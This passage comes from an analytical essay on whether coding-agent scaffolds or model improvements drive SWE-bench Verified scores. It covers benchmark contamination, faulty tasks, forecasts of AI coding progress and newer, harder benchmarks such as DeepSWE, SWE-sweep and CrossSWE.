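This conflicts less with the ties than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues measure everything against HAL's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and they acknowledge that a different baseline would change the results. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Their method probably also understates the model's role, because it first removes the effect of cost, which depends partly on the model's price per token. Like the newer tests, their data show that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On HAL's software-repair tasks, some models did worse with SWE-agent than with the general-purpose scaffold.

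Weaker models seem to gain most from outside help. *CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Coder with SWE-agent, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. Before each run, a separate process analysed the repository and rewrote the issue with hints about where to look and what to change. This raised resolve rates across the three scaffolds, most of all for models that were weak agents. With SWE-agent, Qwen3 Coder went from 183 resolved tasks to 207. When the researchers instead told the models to do this analysis themselves during the run, all three resolved fewer tasks than with no analysis, and Qwen3 Coder fell to 158.

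GPT-5 mini resolved 194 tasks with SWE-agent in that study, or 39% if the count covers all 500. Its official bash-only score is 59.8%. Different teams produced the two results with different settings, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap, but elaborate tools don't guarantee a better score than a plain shell.

### Changing the linear history

*You don't need long context* also tests its recaps with mini-SWE-agent. Whenever a conversation reaches a set length, a new one starts from a summary of it.

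| History on SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Full (standard mini-SWE-agent) | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Summary at 36,000 tokens | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| Summary at 24,000 tokens | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Summary at 18,000 tokens | 74.8% | 85.0% |
| Summary at 12,000 tokens | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Summary after every action | 70.2% | 82.4% |

The best settings gain 4.8 and 4.4 points, or about 1.7 and 2 standard errors. Since each is the best of five settings, the true gains are probably smaller. At the 36,000-token setting, at least half of the runs ended before the agent wrote any summary, so they worked like standard runs, and the whole gain would have to come from the longer ones. Like the 2024 test with SWE-agent, these results hint that keeping the full history slightly lowers some models' scores, but they don't show that mini-SWE-agent's simple history is a serious handicap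 on tasks of this length.

### Why a plain shell may have caught up

The SWE-bench team's explanation is that models now have skills that used to be built into the scaffold. A model trained on many repair tasks can learn to run the code after an edit and fix any errors it notices. It can also learn to print only the relevant lines of a file and to narrow a search that returns too much. Once a model does these things with ordinary commands, special tools for them add little.

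Some of the best support comes from experiments inside Claude Code, in which Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools in one test and the shell in another. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45 both times, so it seems able to get the same result with either the shell or the editing tools. They also cite *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which varied the parts of a single small scaffold and found that capable models did as well with bash alone, at a lower cost.

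Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han mention work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code and improving the two together. If that has happened, the advantage is hard to see in these tests, where recent Claude models do about as well with mini-SWE-agent as with Claude Code.

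But a tie doesn't prove that training is the reason. Scores above 95% leave little room for any scaffold to do better. However, that can't explain the results on the 45 hardest tasks, where several models passed only about half and no scaffold was consistently better. Contamination is harder to exclude, because a model that has memorized the original fix needs little help from any scaffold. As evidence against contamination, Liu and Han found differences of at most 2 points between scaffolds in spreadsheet editing, although they tested only one model there.

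These comparisons also keep the advice in mini-SWE-agent's prompt. They show that a shell with written advice can match a large product, but they don't show that models need no guidance.

Task length may matter more. Most SWE-bench runs fit easily into a model's context window, so scaffolds rarely need to manage long histories. On the 45 hardest tasks, 11 runs of Qwen3.8 27B with mini-SWE-agent ended because the conversation outgrew the window, while Claude Code and OpenCode, which shorten the history automatically, each lost at most one run this way. The effect on the score was small because most of the 11 runs were on tasks that the model also failed with the other scaffolds.

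Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested agents on longer projects, in which an agent handles 20 requests in a row, each starting from the code it left after the previous one. They compared mini-SWE-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi, using four models on 58 such projects. The other scaffold did clearly worse than mini-SWE-agent in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in none. Each request started a new conversation, so even these projects did not test how well a scaffold handles one very long conversation history.

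## What the scores mean for forecasts of coding agents

People who forecast coding agents need to know how much past progress came from better models and how much from better scaffolds. If a 100-line loop already gets most of the available score, they can focus on how fast the models improve.

### From a small gap to a trend

Let S be a model's score with mini-SWE-agent, and G the extra points it gains with the best scaffold available. The best available score is then S + G. From an old model to a new one, it rises by

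(S_new − S_old) + (G_new − G_old).

The bash-only leaderboard measures the first bracket. If G is close to zero for both models, so is the second bracket, and the leaderboard tracks the best available score. A small G also means that existing models have little overhang, the forecasters' term for unused ability that a better scaffold could bring out. A new scaffold is then unlikely to cause a sudden jump in scores, so forecasts should extrapolate the trend across model releases.

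The argument fails if G, the gap between the best scaffold's score and mini-SWE-agent's, is large or changing. If SWE-agent stands in for the best scaffold, G was 10.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Between those two models, the mini-SWE-agent score rose by 12.1 points and the SWE-agent score by 9.2. A forecaster who extrapolated the mini-SWE-agent scores would have overestimated the pace of improvement with SWE-agent by about a third, because part of the rise came from G shrinking.

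In June 2025, Brand and Denain still held in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that scaffolds mattered as much as models. GPT-4o, one of their examples, scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, another scaffold. The largest gap they reported was for DeepSeek R1, which scored 33% with the researchers' own tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's run with Agentless. But they also found that some models often failed to call those tools at all, so this gap may partly reflect a poor match between model and tools.

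### The overhang debate

In an online debate in late 2025, one side argued that simple scaffolds make models look weaker than they are. On this view, products such as Claude Code and Cursor exist because better scaffolds improve performance, and evaluation groups don't specialize in building coding agents. Evaluators therefore face a dilemma, because a weak scaffold may give false reassurance about what a model cannot do, but building a strong one means publicly helping to make agents more capable.

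The other side replied that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with bash alone and about 74% with a fuller setup. Companies advertise SWE-bench scores for new models but not for Claude Code or Cursor, which suggests that scaffolds add little on such tests. Evaluators had also worked hard to improve their scaffolds and gained less than they would have by waiting six months for better models. This side was less certain about open-ended work, but doubted that even the best scaffold of the next three years would help more than six months of model progress.

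A seven-point gap matters because it means about a fifth fewer failures. Part of the gap may come from the model, since 74% is close to the 74.5% scored by Opus 4.1, a slightly newer version. Later ties between mini-SWE-agent and vendor scaffolds support the second side, at least for short repairs.

The second side took a different kind of overhang more seriously. Further training had brought out ability in reasoning models that earlier training had left unused, and nobody knew how much remained. Comparing scaffolds cannot show how much, because the model stays the same. Gains from further training would become part of the trend as new models were released, but they could also make the trend jump.

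### METR's test on longer tasks

METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, compared scaffolds in February 2026 on tasks outside SWE-bench. It used the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, explains. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

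METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a loop much like mini-SWE-agent's that takes an action, reads the result and repeats. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them. For the comparison, METR ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, nearly an even split, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard.

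Only the Opus 4.5 result supports a minimal scaffold, because the GPT-5 comparison used Triframe, which is more elaborate than Codex. METR describes Codex as a fairly simple loop with a better editing tool. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each vendor scaffold with the stronger of its own two scaffolds for that model.

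The researcher checked whether the vendor scaffolds had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens, and its results with Claude Code were still improving near the limit. Raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. The researcher also corrected some scores after finding that the grader had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

GPT-5 in Codex also often ended by offering more help to a user who did not exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan. Better prompts might have helped moderately. The GPT-5-Codex model might also suit Codex better than GPT-5 does, although the researcher doubted that switching to it would more than double the time horizon. The test therefore makes a very large overhang unlikely for these two models, but a moderate one is still possible.

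### How forecasts of SWE-bench Verified turned out

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people to predict the best score by the end of 2025, in a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Ten people answered the same question in February 2025 on the forecasting site Metaculus (*What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, 2025).

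| Forecast | Target date | Forecast score | Best overall | Best official mini-SWE-agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 65% in July, 67.6% in August |
| AI Digest survey (median) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 74.4% |
| Metaculus (median) | End of 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% | 74.4% |

All three forecasts were too high. The survey's median was 7 points above the best overall score and nearly 14 above the best mini-SWE-agent score, so its apparent error almost doubles when it is compared with mini-SWE-agent results alone.

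Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Binksmith and colleagues counted only single attempts, so they excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, which was the best of five attempts. Two online reviews of *AI 2027* also used different scores. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* put the best score in mid-2025 at 75%, whereas *Checking in on AI-2027* used a score of 80% for Opus 4.1 and so judged the forecast much closer to what happened. The 80% probably includes several attempts per task.

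Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined survey respondents' reasons. Some expected reasoning models to suit coding tasks, and some noted that AI companies were optimising for this benchmark. Others argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start rising. None of these reasons depends on better scaffolds, so neglecting scaffolds does not explain the overshoot.

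The forecasters expected these scores slightly too early. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, above all three forecasts. The score that the Metaculus group forecast for the end of 2025 came at most eight months late.

Over the same period, progress on longer coding tasks came closer to forecasts than progress on SWE-bench Verified did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts the starting SWE-bench Verified score at 72%, so the benchmark gained only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast for mid-2025. But METR's time horizon for coding at an 80% success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. It grew at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

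### What a score of 97% can mean

Faulty tasks in the benchmark limit what the highest scores can show. Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

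OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) implies a higher share. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. In another, the issue describes one bug but the tests check fixes for three.

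If a model could never pass a faulty task fairly, the highest fair score would be 90 to 95% by Brand and Denain's estimate and about 84% by OpenAI's count. Opus 5 resolved 485 tasks, so it would have passed at least 10 to 35 faulty tasks by the first estimate and at least 67 by the second. Some of these may have been difficult rather than impossible, since a model can guess a conventional function name. Brand and Denain also judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound on how many were faulty.

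A model may also have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized benchmark content. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Some task containers also included the project's later history, which contained the published fix. Epoch AI removes that history for its own SWE-bench runs.

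Using the same agent for every model does not correct for faulty tasks or memorized solutions. A score of 97% is still good evidence that a model with a shell can fix most small, well-described bugs in these 12 projects, but those two problems could account for the entire difference between 93% and 97%.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one project developers apply. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR adjusted the results for their strictness. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

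The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human developers usually can. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. If that holds, extrapolating test scores would overstate both how useful agents are now and how fast their usefulness is growing.

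### The same agent on harder work

Several newer benchmarks use mini-SWE-agent on harder tasks, so their scores allow a comparison in which the scaffold stays largely the same.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | DeepSWE: 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | DeepSWE: 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | DeepSWE: 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | SWE-sweep: 2.5% |
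| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | SWE-sweep: 4.7% |

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported the DeepSWE scores above, which date from the benchmark's launch in May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were almost level on SWE-bench Verified but 16 points apart on DeepSWE. Haiku 4.5 solved two thirds of the SWE-bench Verified tasks but none of the DeepSWE tasks.

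A revised version, DeepSWE 1.1, followed in June. The highest score in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is 79.0%, which Meta reported in October for its model Muse Wonder, with no scaffold listed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 75.2%. Models cannot have reached such scores on new tasks by remembering old fixes, so much of the recent progress must be real.

SWE-sweep gives the agent a whole repository without a bug report, so the agent has to find the bugs itself (杨, 2026, *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a Chinese news article). The benchmark has 100 repositories with 4,100 known bugs, and an agent could in principle find all of them from the code, its comments and its tests. As in SWE-bench, a fix must pass a hidden test without breaking existing tests.

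The best model in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, fixed 9.5% of the bugs, or about four per repository, at an average cost of $32.50 per repository. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed half as many and cost more than twice as much. Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over mini-SWE-agent. The low scores understate what the agents found, because agents get no credit for real bugs outside the list. Still, Sol's fall from 96.2% to 4.7% suggests that a good bug report contributes a lot to a high SWE-bench score.

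ProgramBench tests whether agents can rebuild whole programs without the source code. Yang and colleagues found in May 2026 that none of nine models fully reproduced any of its 200 programs. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Full reproduction is a strict standard, because the median program has 770 tests and an agent must pass all of them. These scores also predate the models that reached 96% or more on SWE-bench Verified.

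Some models used only a small part of the 1,000 calls they were allowed per program. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 and Opus 4.7 averaged 93. A scaffold that sent the model back to check its work after a first submission might get better results, so scores on long tasks may understate what models can do in a way that scores on short repairs do not.

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on changes that span several repositories, such as a library and a program that depends on it. It includes only tasks that failed until every repository had its fix. Two thirds of the 171 tasks involve changing more than 200 lines, compared with an average of 33 in the original SWE-bench. In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 58.5% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resolved 52.6%.

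Coordinating changes across repositories explains only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues asked for a change to one repository at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose by 6 points to 64.6%, so it still failed more than a third of these smaller tasks.

Stricter grading lowers scores too. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks that include building features and following a project's conventions. Using mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61.8% on the basic measure and 39.3% on the stricter "tasteful" solve rate.

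### From short repairs to long projects

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, so once a model solves nearly all of them, the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that can handle a day's work from one that can handle a month's. METR's time horizon covers longer tasks, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Success on single tasks also does not carry over directly to a chain of them. If a project consisted of 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and one uncorrected mistake ruined the whole, the chance of finishing would be

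0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

Coding agents can notice and fix mistakes, which raises their chance of success. But early decisions can make later steps harder, and tests may not reveal the problem until long afterward. A success rate on separate repair tasks doesn't measure either effect.

Long projects could also change how much scaffolds matter. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of successive changes to the same codebase, accepts that bash is enough for a model to work through software tasks, but argues that specialised scaffolds make agents more reliable and efficient. The SWE-sweep result and Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests give little support for that argument so far, though neither tests weeks of continuous work. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that scaffolds add little on short repairs, but has much less evidence for long projects.

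Low scores on the harder benchmarks are no safer to extrapolate than high scores on the old one. With the same agent, GPT-6 Astra doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.7% score on SWE-sweep, so that score was not a lasting limit. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and most of these benchmarks are less than a year old.
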